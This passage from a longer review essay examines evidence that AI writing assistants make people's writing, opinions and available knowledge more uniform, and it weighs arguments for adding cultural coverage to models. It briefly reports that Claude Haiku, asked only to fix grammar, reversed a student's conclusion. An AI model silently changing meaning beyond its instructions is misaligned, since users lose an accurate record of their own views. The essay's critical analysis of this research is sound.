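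Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the suggestions pushed Indians toward American styles. They compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who wrote alone, and Americans who had suggestions with Indians who wrote alone. The Indians moved toward unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans moved toward unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both shifts are small, and the study doesn't test whether the first is reliably larger. Indians also took more of their text from the suggestions (53% against 42%), which could explain their larger shift. The significance tests also overstate the certainty, because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them. A safer reading is that both groups moved toward the model's style, which was already closer to American writing.

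The suggestions had an obvious slant. The first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Even so, most Indian participants kept to their own subjects. Christmas was chosen by 3 of the 24 who wrote without suggestions and 5 of the 36 who had them. A slightly smaller share chose an Indian public figure with suggestions (16 of 36) than without (13 of 24).

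The descriptions changed more. One person who wrote alone about Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, earthen lamps and the worship of cows. Another, who wrote with suggestions, described lights, sweets, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". An unaided account of biryani mentioned the Malabar style and its nutmeg, while an assisted one praised "rich flavors and spices". These examples are illustrations the researchers picked, so they do not show how common the pattern was. Better grammar does not seem to explain the convergence, since errors fell by similar amounts in both countries.

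### Trends in hundreds of thousands of texts

The participants in that experiment wrote for only a few minutes. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, looked for homogenization in ordinary use, using more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. The largest part covers about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 abstracts of computer science papers, from 2018 onward. For each month, the researchers scored the complexity of the writing and calculated how much the scores varied.

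After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, this variation began to fall or fell faster in all three collections. Only the local news showed a sudden drop at the release, and the variation among abstracts had already been shrinking for years. The researchers also tested whether a rise in the share of AI-written text preceded a fall in variation. It did for Reddit and the abstracts but not for the local news. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used data from the previous 20 months in a series only 83 months long.

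Other things changed after 2022, so the trends alone cannot show that AI was the cause. The decline is also not universal. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found little change in the grammar and vocabulary of New York Times articles over the period it examined.

Sourati and colleagues therefore added an experiment. They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite them. The main results cover two instructions, to rephrase the text or to correct its syntax. The variation in complexity fell significantly in ten of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text. It fell most, by about half, when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories. When the same model corrected the syntax of the abstracts, the variation rose, though not significantly. All three models are now old, but this part of the study does show cause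 and effect, since the originals and the rewritten versions differ only in what the models did.

Rewriting also hid clues about the writers. The researchers trained classifiers to guess people's age, politics and other traits from their texts, using writers whose traits were known. The accuracy score fell by about six points on average after rewriting but stayed above chance. The classifiers more often mistook the writers for older people, men and Democrats. As in the experiment with Indians and Americans, the texts moved toward the style of certain groups rather than losing all signs of group identity.

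### Does the meaning change too?

Nature Asia's *Writing tools make language more similar* (2026), a press summary of this research, describes the styles as converging "without changing the overall meaning". This claim is based on an embedding model's comparison of the originals with the rewritten versions, in which 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95. A high score does not rule out a change of opinion, because an essay can reverse its conclusion and keep nearly all of its topics and words.

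Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, conclude that using LLMs changes the meaning of what people write. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Essays that took neither side were 68.9% more common among heavy users of the model than in the group without AI.

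Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it, so that figure isn't quite the result of a randomized trial. Someone with no firm view on money and happiness might both rely on the model and write a neutral essay. The 28 people who used the model lightly or not at all wrote much like those without access. A fair test would compare all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't.

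A second part of the study avoids this problem. It uses 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same first drafts using the same comments. The students' revisions made small changes in many directions, while the models' revisions made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar.

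One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the "persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar correction reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and it is hard to describe that edit as a change of style. This is a single example, though, and the measure behind the general finding again mixes wording with meaning.

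In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) doubts that similar wording is evidence of similar ideas. He separates the two by studying computer code, in which programmers can use the same method with different names and commands. His data cover 2019 to mid-2026 and consist of 61,565 programs from 285 contests on Kaggle, where people compete to solve the same data problem.

Programs that use random numbers often set a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes the results repeatable. Many programmers choose 42, a joke from a comic novel. He estimates that the share of seed-setting programs that used 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% by May 2026.

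Burtch then compared whole programs both by their words and symbols and with an embedding model designed to recognize what code does. After ChatGPT's release, the programs' wording became more alike, but the similarity of their approaches did not change significantly. The result was similar for people who had entered contests before ChatGPT existed, so newcomers do not explain it.

Although the change in approach was not significant, the estimate for the average distance between programs is too imprecise to rule out a monthly decline as large as the one in wording. Burtch's second measure, which counts the independent ways in which a contest's programs differ, supports his conclusion more strongly. On the first measure, approaches were also slightly more alike in contests with more signs of AI use, by about half as much as wording. Contestants also want to beat one another, which gives them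 a strong reason to try something different that somebody writing a routine email doesn't have.

His explanation is that people's work converges in whatever they leave to the model. Programmers choose the algorithm and let the assistant name the variables, so only the names converge. This fits much of the other evidence. Most Indian participants chose their own festival but accepted stock phrases to describe it. People who used GPT-4o mini only for information or advice kept their own positions.

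It also suggests that ideas will converge when people delegate judgement as well. Abdulhai and colleagues looked at reviews of papers for a 2026 AI conference that a detection program had classified as wholly human or wholly AI-written. The AI-written reviews commented on whether results were reproducible more than twice as often, and they gave higher scores. (The abstract puts the difference in scores at a full point, but the averages in the paper are 4.43 and 4.13.)

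The grammar corrections don't fit as well, because no student had left the conclusion to the assistant. An assistant can change more than its user asked for, and a user who doesn't reread the text may never notice.

Style and meaning are harder to separate in cultural content than in code. How directly a condolence letter mentions the death is a matter of style, but also part of what the letter conveys to the widow. If a passage about Diwali keeps the sweets but drops the goddess, the topic is the same and every sentence may be true, but a Hindu reader could reasonably say that the main point is missing. So a finding that AI changes "only" style would still matter to a community whose manners are part of its culture.

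### Where in training the sameness begins

A developer who wants more varied output needs to know which stage of training to change. Many researchers blame post-training for reducing variety. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* found that models trained to follow instructions used less varied grammar, and especially less varied vocabulary, than models without that training. But the instruction-trained models were also newer, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of post-training.

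Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, gave 100 open-ended requests to four models at successive stages of post-training and collected 50 answers to each request. The answers were already very similar after training on example answers, and later training on ranked answers and rewards made them only a little more similar.

The team then tested whether the example answers had caused this. They fine-tuned a small base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. When asked for metaphors on those five topics, the model still used certain metaphors clearly more often than others for most of them, such as time as a river. Adding one training example that used an already common metaphor made that metaphor more common. Adding an example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and the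 river still appeared in 48% of the metaphors about time.

Finally, they tested base models, which have no post-training. When Llama completed a sentence about time, its comparisons ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot's answer might, 87% of the metaphors compared time to a river. In the same test, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 tended to call time a thief.

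Fortier and colleagues conclude that post-training can reveal and amplify such preferences but not introduce them. The claim that it cannot introduce them is too strong, because their own model learned the sandwich after five to seven copies of the example. The experiments do show that pretraining had already produced both the favourites and the variety, and that answering like an assistant brings out the favourites. How pretraining produces them is unknown. The team did not study the training text in detail, and in a preliminary check, a comparison's frequency in the text did not by itself predict the favourite. Real models therefore follow a less tidy pattern than the squared shares in the condolence example. Recent pretraining data may also contain chatbot answers, so some of the sameness could come from earlier assistants.

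These tests cover only five topics and small models, so they are only weak evidence about culture. If the same holds for customs, a few post-training examples may not be enough to make a model use an expression that is rare in its pretraining text.

### From texts to cultures

People may write more alike when they use an assistant, then return to their own habits without it. For assistants to change a culture, enough of its members have to keep using the model's forms of expression when they write or speak unaided, and their own forms have to become rarer.

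There is some evidence that people pick up language habits from AI models. According to Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reviewed 740,249 hours of content and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", had become more common in everyday conversation. This suggests that AI influences speech, but not that speech has become less varied, since people may have added these words to their vocabulary without dropping others.

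Overall variety can fall without cultures becoming more alike. If Indians came to write more like other Indians, and Americans more like other Americans, total variety could fall while the two countries stayed as different as before. Cultures can also become more alike while variety rises. Indians who adopted some American habits and kept their own would make Indian writing both more varied and more like American writing. Something similar happened within individual texts in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, where Indians who received AI suggestions used a wider range of words in each text, which brought them level with the Americans.

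Sourati and colleagues measured total variety on English-language sites and did not sort the writers by culture. Agarwal and colleagues compared Indians and Americans, but their participants were a small group of online workers, all writing in English on one occasion. Their experiment shows that an assistant can make Indians and Americans write more alike while they are using it. It cannot support their description of the results as "concrete evidence of AI colonialism", which is a claim about whole societies. To find out whether Indian writing is changing, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and study what they write without the assistant, in Hindi or Tamil as well as in English.

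## Whether model outputs change beliefs, identity and shared knowledge

Besides a way of writing, members of a society share some beliefs about how to live, a body of knowledge, and words for experiences that would otherwise be hard to explain. Several researchers argue that AI models now help form all three, because so many people get explanations and advice from them.

### Models as cultural technologies

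Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025), in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, compare large models with print, markets and bureaucracies. They think a model is closer to a way of organizing and passing on what other people have produced, and that picturing it mainly as a mind of its own is misleading. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, a census reduces millions of households to a few categories, and a model turns a huge body of text into an answer. People can then draw on far more knowledge than they could gather themselves, but they lose much of the detail. Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026), in *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, suggest that models could matter as much to culture as early writing, markets or governments did.

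The comparison helps explain how a technology can change a culture without anyone intending it. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) takes an example from the political scientist James C. Scott, who argued that a state can act only on what its standard categories record. A form with one box for religion has no room for a person who worships at both a temple and a church. If schools and courts all rely on the form, that person may start to pick one. The comparison also draws attention to a model's institutional setting, including who owns it and what else people can consult.

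The history of printing does not settle whether models will make people more alike. Printing helped standardize the spelling of national languages, but it also let religious dissenters circulate their pamphlets. That societies coped with print does not show that they will cope with models, because a press copies what an author wrote, while a model composes the text. Liu (2026), in *AI与人*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that Sourati and other researchers see this as the main difference between models and earlier technologies. Historical parallels can therefore suggest where to look for effects, but only studies of people who use models can show how large those effects are.

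### Attitudes after writing with a biased assistant

The best evidence concerns beliefs. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers randomly assigned about a third to write alone and the rest to see suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

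People who wrote with an assistant argued for its side about twice as often as people who wrote alone. They may simply have accepted convenient text, so the researchers also surveyed participants' opinions afterward. Of those who had written alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had the favourable assistant, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. Both shifts are small by the usual standards and less than half as large as the shift in what people wrote.

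Laziness does not fully explain why participants' posts leaned toward the assistant's side. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5% whole, and the posts of those who spent four to six minutes on the task still leaned that way. Few people noticed the slant. When the suggestions matched their opinion, 10% said they were unbalanced, compared with 30% when the suggestions opposed it.

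Members of the same team, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, have since run two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total. *Science Advances* published them on March 11, 2026, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in schools (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Those who saw GPT-3.5's suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone.

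Writing alongside the suggestions seems to influence opinions beyond the effect of the arguments they contain, though the experiments cannot show why. The researchers gave another group the same arguments as a list to read before writing, and this had a weaker effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people with an assistant who accepted none of its words. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, or the model's arguments may come to mind more easily.

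Unlike the earlier work, the second experiment recorded people's opinions before they wrote. The researchers surveyed 1,097 people weeks in advance, then had each write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with a biased assistant moved from their earlier opinions toward its position, while people without an assistant did not. Some participants got a warning about the bias before writing and others got an explanation afterward, but neither helped, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*).

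Nobody knows how long these shifts last. Both studies measured opinions soon after the writing task and did not follow up. The second experiment included a gap of several weeks, but it came before the writing, so Liu's statement that the influence was still there in surveys weeks later looks like a mix-up.

Reading AI-written text may also be enough to change opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people saw AI-written summaries that favoured one side of a public debate. Across four issues, their attitudes ended up closer to the summary's position than those of people who saw no summary. The shift was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle.

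These experiments do not show that models change a culture's values. The researchers deliberately made the models one-sided, while an ordinary assistant often gives a neutral answer about the death penalty. An ordinary assistant's slant is more likely to appear in personal advice, like the individualist tilt found in the audit of ten countries. None of these experiments tested whether months of such advice change what someone thinks a daughter owes her parents. That belief may be much harder to change than an opinion about school tests, because people learn it in childhood and their relatives still hold it. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic partly because few people have entrenched views about it.

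A shift in attitudes also does not necessarily make people more alike. In the 2023 experiment, the two assistants pushed their users apart. People would converge only if most of them used models that leaned the same way. This is plausible for some values, since the models in the survey studies all fell on the same side of the map of countries. Even a small influence could then matter, because it would not cancel out across users, whereas the influence of rival newspapers might. A ten-point change would decide many referendums if it lasted until polling day.

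### How cheap answers could make rare knowledge disappear

An assistant can also change what people know by leaving things out. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2025), Peterson describes how the range of knowledge available to people narrows over time. Models mostly repeat views near the middle of the range in their training text. Asking a model is much easier than searching a library, so people stop using the sources that contain rarer views. *Doom Researching* (2026) adds that people then write new texts based on what they learned from models, and developers train the next models on those texts.

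An invented example shows how the effort of looking things up drives the process. Suppose 5% of the books about a famine include the villagers' own account of its cause, and models never mention it. Someone who reads five books at random has a 23% chance of finding the account, because 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23. If the people who look into the famine later write the next books, and 22% of those who have come across the account include it, its share of new books stays at 5%.

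If nine out of ten people ask a model instead, only 2.3% of all people come across the villagers' account, and its share of new books falls to 0.5%. A person who still reads five of these new books has only a 2.5% chance of finding it. The account has become rare because fewer people had a reason to look for it, even though nobody censored it or argued against it and the old books are still available.

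An account that a model leaves out may survive if people know that the model omits things and care about what is missing, because some of them will still look for it. Historians have a professional reason to look, but a student who wants a quick summary has little reason to and may not suspect that another account exists.

Knowledge that survives in an archive can still drop out of public debate. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that the most accessible information influences which issues people consider important, and so which ones politicians take up. If a few models supply most of that information, their developers gain some control over the agenda, whether or not they want it.

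Another version of the argument concerns lost human effort. When people solve problems themselves, they leave behind knowledge that others can use, such as a forum post or a corrected manual, but an AI agent that does the work may leave nothing. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) reviews a model of this effect and accepts that the risk is real, but notes that the predicted collapse depends on how sharply people reduce their effort, which the model's creators did not measure. It also finds their assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge increasingly hard to defend.

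### Measuring the range of claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested part of Peterson's argument in *What and Whose Knowledge?* by measuring how varied models' answers are. In a study they have since updated, they asked 27 models about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Falklands War. They worded each request in 200 ways, such as asking for an essay or an explanation. A program split the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

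To compare the models, they used a measure that ecologists apply to species, called Hill-Shannon diversity:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If a model made 100 different claims equally often, D would be 100, and it would be lower if the model made a few of them most of the time. In the earlier example of condolence letters, endings in the proportions 60%, 30% and 10% give a D of about 2.5, which means the letters are about as varied as if they had 2.5 equally common endings. The model's proportions of 78%, 20% and 2% give a D of about 1.8.

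For comparison, the team analysed up to 40 web pages from a Google search on each topic. The first three rows below come from a statistical model of all the results.

| Source | Average diversity of claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Models answering from memory | about 940 |
| The same models with retrieved web pages | about 1,600 |
| Google search | about 3,110 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |

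Search was therefore 18.7% more varied than the best model. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), the press release behind many news reports, reverses the comparison and says GPT-5 is at least 18.7% less varied than Google. The correct figure is about 16%. The real gap between search and the models is probably larger, because the sampled web pages captured less of the variety in search than the sampled answers captured of the variety in the models.

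Models' answers have nevertheless become more varied over about three years in every family studied except Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 made the largest gains over their predecessors. This is evidence that models need not get narrower with each generation. Knowledge collapse is still possible, because the overall range of information people get could narrow if they moved from search to chatbots faster than chatbots improved. Using a larger model does not by itself solve the problem, since the small models in the study gave more varied answers than the large ones.

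The results also bear on whose knowledge people get from the models. For eight countries, the team matched the models' claims about local events and public figures with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The answers reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones in five countries, and the local articles significantly more in none. This is partly unsurprising because all the requests were in English, and someone who asks in the local language might get a different answer. But someone who asks in English about another country's history is likely to get the version that English speakers already have.

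The study measures variety rather than quality, so a source that adds ten false claims to ten true ones scores higher than one with only the true ones. It also compares what is available to a whole population. One person who reads the top search result may learn less than one who asks GPT-5. The topics all had fairly good English Wikipedia articles, so the test left out the obscure subjects for which Peterson's worry is most serious.

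None of this measures what people know. To show a collapse of knowledge, researchers would have to find that people who rely on models are less likely than others to know the rarer facts about a subject, and that these facts are also disappearing from new books and websites.

One proposed safeguard is to use many different models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or sixteen copies of a small model. They then trained each group for ten rounds on text its members had produced. A single model predicted real Wikipedia text best at first but soon got worse. Over all ten rounds, groups of four did best on average. Having several models still helped when the researchers mixed in 10% real text each round.

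The experiment used tiny models and tested how well they predicted text, which is only loosely related to the variety of ideas. It also made the models different by training them on different data, whereas competing companies often train on much the same data, so having more companies may not help much. Liu describes a test of creative thinking in which 22 AI models gave individually more original answers than 102 people did, but the models' answers were more alike than the people's.

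### Words for one's own experience

A community also needs concepts that let its members recognize an experience and explain it to others. Philosophers call these hermeneutical, or interpretive, resources. Miranda Fricker introduced the idea of hermeneutical injustice in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). People suffer it when they cannot easily understand or communicate an important experience because the shared concepts don't cover it, and this is because people like them had little part in forming those concepts. Her best-known example is sexual harassment. Before the term came into use in the 1970s, many women struggled to explain what was wrong with behaviour that others called flirting.

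Fricker contrasts hermeneutical injustice with testimonial injustice, in which listeners understand what a person says but do not believe it because of who the person is. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) illustrates testimonial injustice with Flint, Michigan, where residents could describe their foul tap water but officials dismissed their complaints. The water later turned out to contain lead. The paper's example of hermeneutical injustice is the position of transgender people in a society with little understanding of gender variance. Other people misread what they describe, which can leave them without medical care, work or housing.

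Kay and colleagues extend both kinds of injustice to generative AI. A model can repeat prejudices that make a group less credible, and people can deliberately use it to fabricate material that does the same. It can also lack the concepts it needs to interpret a group's experiences, which they call generative hermeneutical ignorance. And it can give people unequal access to knowledge, for instance by working better in some languages than in others. Answers in English tend to follow English-language accounts of other countries, which is arguably a mild case of this.

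Suppose a Filipino woman asks a model whether to turn down a job abroad. She mentions *utang na loob*, a debt of gratitude that can bind a person to parents or benefactors for life. The model might translate the phrase correctly and still treat the debt as guilt she should overcome. If she accepts that reading, the model has changed how she understands her situation. If millions of others do the same, the older meaning may become harder to explain, even to other Filipinos.

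She may also find the answer obtuse and ask her aunt. Members of the community still have the concept and teach it to their children, so a model's lack of it is not yet a gap in what the community understands. That lack becomes an injustice in Fricker's sense more readily when people have to go through the model to be heard, for example if a hospital used one to summarize patients' complaints. Some users may also welcome the new reading. A woman whose family uses *utang na loob* to keep her at home might be glad to have a word for emotional pressure, just as earlier women were glad to have a name for harassment.

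Kay and colleagues call the evidence of injustice in generative AI "overwhelming". There is plenty of evidence that models' outputs misrepresent groups, including the descriptions of African and Asian cities in the erasure study, but little evidence that they affect identity. None of the studies described here shows that using models changes how people understand themselves, or that a concept is falling out of use in a community. The closest result is from the writing experiment, in which one person's text about Diwali, written with suggestions, left out the goddess. A text written in a few minutes doesn't show what the festival means to that person.

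The little direct evidence available points the other way, though it is just as thin. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, worked with LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, where same-sex marriage has been legal since 2019 but online hostility is common. They interviewed ten people, designed a chatbot with eight and had eleven try it. The chatbot looked up relevant material and could help a user reflect on an experience or work out a reply to a hostile post. Participants said it helped them reinterpret hostile messages and explore their identities. These are impressions from a handful of people who tried a prototype. Members of the community helped build it, so the result is weak evidence about the default answers of a general-purpose model.

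On a larger scale, Kommers and colleagues are hopeful that language models could help institutions take more notice of what an illness or a ritual means to the people involved. Institutions usually reduce people to numbers, such as a patient's length of stay in hospital, because nobody has time to read thousands of detailed accounts. Language models can read them. The paper is an argument and does not test such a system. It also warns that a model might settle on one meaning where a community has several.

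### Do cultures resist sameness?

Some researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how ideas and customs spread and change, expect cultures to withstand these pressures. Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, points to the history of globalization. Liu reports his view that some large-scale measures of diversity, such as the number of languages, have fallen, while new cultures have kept emerging on a smaller scale. Liu adds that people want to be distinctive. Some now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI because they fear readers will think a machine wrote their text.

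Some evidence supports this reply. Bentley and colleagues examined the abstracts of more than 2.7 million scientific papers posted online since 2010. After 2023, when AI writing tools became common, the vocabulary grew faster than the earlier trend predicted, and the list of the most common words changed more from year to year. They conclude that language models do not appear to have reduced the variety of words so far. But new research subjects may account for some of the new words. Abstracts can also become more alike in other ways even as their vocabulary grows. Sourati and colleagues found that computer science abstracts have become more alike in complexity.

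People can also correct for a bad source. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation that builds on Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of cultural evolution. In the paradox, copying takes less effort than finding things out for oneself, but a population that can copy does no better in the long run, because copiers add no new information and what they copy goes out of date. Adding an AI system that tracks the population's average did not change this. The population did do better in the long run when people who had copied something that failed could then learn for themselves.

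That remedy depends on noticing the failure. A cook can tell when a recipe has gone wrong, but a student who never hears the villagers' account of the famine has no failed result to correct, and the summary may be good enough for an exam. Acting on a wish to be distinctive also depends on noticing the model's influence. People can avoid a word like "delve" once they know that chatbots overuse it, but most participants in the autocomplete experiments did not notice the bias in the suggestions, and warning them made no difference. Resistance is therefore likely to be stronger in style, where people can see what they are copying, than in beliefs or in knowledge that a model leaves out.

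A novelist may gain from an unusual voice, while an immigrant applying for an office job may have good reason to sound like everyone else. Large communities have enough people who benefit from standing out to keep producing new forms. A language with a few hundred elderly speakers may not, and the new subcultures in Acerbi's argument do not replace it. If a young person from such a community joins an international fan group online, she gains a culture, but if the group uses English, joining it does not help her talk to her grandmother.

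## Reasons to add cultural content

A developer can decide whether its model works in a particular language and what the training data include about the people who speak it, though it cannot make young people speak their grandparents' language. Those who want developers to add such material argue that models should serve everyone equally, that cultural groups deserve recognition, that people have a right to take part in cultural life, or that diversity benefits everyone.

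### Equal service

The argument from equal service has three premises:

- Companies offer the same general-purpose models to people in most countries.
- People whose language or circumstances are poorly covered in the training data get worse answers for the same effort.
- A company that offers a service to everyone should not give some users a worse one if it can fix the problem at a reasonable cost.

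It follows that developers should add what is missing.

There is good evidence that models give worse answers about less widely documented cultural facts. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local school, university and licensing exams. It separates widely documented facts about a place, such as a major historical event, from facts recorded mainly in local sources, such as the name of a traditional instrument. Four leading commercial models averaged about 84% on the widely documented facts and 69% on the local ones. In an earlier study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

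The gap in *INCLUDE-2.0* follows partly from its definition of a local question as one whose answer major English-language reference works did not reliably cover. The clustering of failures by country is more informative. On 13.6% of the questions about particular places, the 23 models together did no better than random guessing, whether asked in the original language or English. That share was above 30% for a few countries, and among countries with many questions it was highest for Ghana and Nigeria.

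Models also have gaps in their knowledge of rich countries' culture. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 models that anyone can download on quiz questions in six European languages. The models did well on history and geography but worse on celebrities, music, films and news. They averaged 51% in English and French but 45% in Dutch. All 30 correctly gave the diameter of a golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only four correctly identified what was on a pin in *The Hunger Games*.

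A poor answer does not always mean that the facts are missing, since the model may just be bad at the language. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate these causes in 13 languages and about 80 models. They asked questions about local culture and general questions, each in both the local language and English, and estimated a model's ability in each case on a scale that allows for how hard the questions are. They then calculated

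knowledge gap = (local − English, cultural questions) − (local − English, general questions)

For Telugu and Nepali, the average was −0.27 − (−1.22) = +0.95, because the models were only slightly worse at questions about local culture in these languages than in English, but much worse at general questions. The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of the combinations of model and language. Zhang and colleagues conclude that poor answers in a local language come largely from weak command of that language rather than from missing cultural knowledge.

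That goes a little too far, because a model with hardly any information about Nepal in either language could have the same positive gap. For Ghana and Nigeria, models often fail in both languages, so they do seem to lack the facts. A developer may need more ordinary Telugu text to serve Telugu speakers and more local sources to serve Ghanaians.

### What users report

Exam questions differ greatly from what most people ask a chatbot. Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) describes a survey of 81 people from more than 22 countries, recruited through social media and research contacts. Half worked in technology, most were fluent in English, and 85% used AI at least daily.

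Thirty-eight percent of respondents rated AI's understanding of their culture below 5 out of 10, and 63% said it had violated their cultural norms at least once. Respondents most wanted more help with creative writing, translation and messages to other people. They also mentioned local information, legal and government matters, and health.

One person asked in Kajkavian, a variety of Croatian, whether the number 11 tram was running and could not get an answer, though English questions about a Toronto line got answers even when they used the line's nicknames. Someone in Egypt asked in English what a wedding costs on average and got an estimate unrelated to Egyptian weddings. Others complained that answers in German used the wrong level of formality, or that answers in Korean and Hindi gave Western accounts of history.

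The survey shows what goes wrong but not how often, because people with complaints were probably more likely to take part. Some of its percentages also use a low cutoff. The 67% it reports as expecting AI to marginalize or stereotype their culture includes everyone who chose 3 or more on a five-point scale. But the survey may also miss the people AI serves worst. The Center for Global Development points out that early users in poor countries tend to be wealthy and may speak an international language.

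Of the respondents whose main language was not English, 89.5% switched languages when using AI, usually to English and mainly because they expected better answers. For local facts, switching to English may get them worse answers. The four commercial models that Romanou and colleagues tested scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher on questions about particular places when the questions were in the original language rather than English, though poor translations may explain some of the difference.

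### How much better coverage would achieve

English accounts for nearly half of web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026), while languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. These figures describe the raw material for training and don't directly measure the quality of answers.

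Language is only one of several barriers to using AI. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that in May 2025, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries. In low-income countries, five gigabytes of mobile data cost more than 15% of an average person's budget.

*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir et al., 2025), a Microsoft study, tried to isolate the effect of language on AI use. In countries whose main language has little text online, 9.9% of working-age people used AI, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age reduced the gap from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1 (95% confidence interval: 0.4 to 3.8).

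The paper's classification of countries is rough. It treats Nigeria as well supplied because the country's dominant language is English, though Nigeria is among the countries that models most often lack facts about. It treats Indonesia as poorly supplied, although the paper lists Indonesian among the languages with a moderate amount of text. Better coverage would probably lead more people to use AI, but most of the difference in use between countries would remain.

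No publisher has to produce an edition for every country, but a company has a weaker case for serving people unequally if it markets its product as useful to anyone for almost anything. The case is weaker still if a school or clinic has made the product hard to avoid.

The company could also point out that users who know context is missing can supply it themselves. In the Portuguese test, one instruction about the country more than doubled Gemini's score. An Egyptian can see that an estimate for a wedding is wrong, but a tenant who gets another country's eviction rules may not realize that they don't apply.

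Cost is a harder problem. Supporting a language with hundreds of millions of speakers can help many people at a low cost per person. The same money spent on a language with a few thousand speakers helps far fewer, and the argument from equal service does not establish how much extra a company should spend to reach them.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Better service could make countries more dependent on a few foreign companies. If ChatGPT became excellent in Yoruba, a Nigerian company building a Yoruba model would lose many potential customers, and Yoruba speakers would have to accept the prices and rules of a California company. APC and Derechos Digitales (2025), two digital rights organizations, argue in a submission to a UN study that such concentrated power raises urgent questions about cultural sovereignty. In *Aligning AI with Culture*, published in Communications of the ACM, Fabro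 Steibel, who heads a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, says that a country with its own model can produce technology as well as consume it.

Dependence on AI suppliers is a reason to want several of them, but it is a poor reason to keep the existing models bad at Yoruba, because many Nigerians would go on using them in English and be just as dependent. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends that developing countries adapt AI to local languages and make sure national systems work with several providers, without trying to build giant models of their own.

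Countries that avoid the big companies currently have to use less accurate models. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, the best downloadable model was 12.4 points less accurate than the best commercial one. But no supplier is best in every language. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest overall score and came first in 55 of the 91 languages, though most of its losses in the other 36 were too narrow to be statistically significant.

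### Recognition

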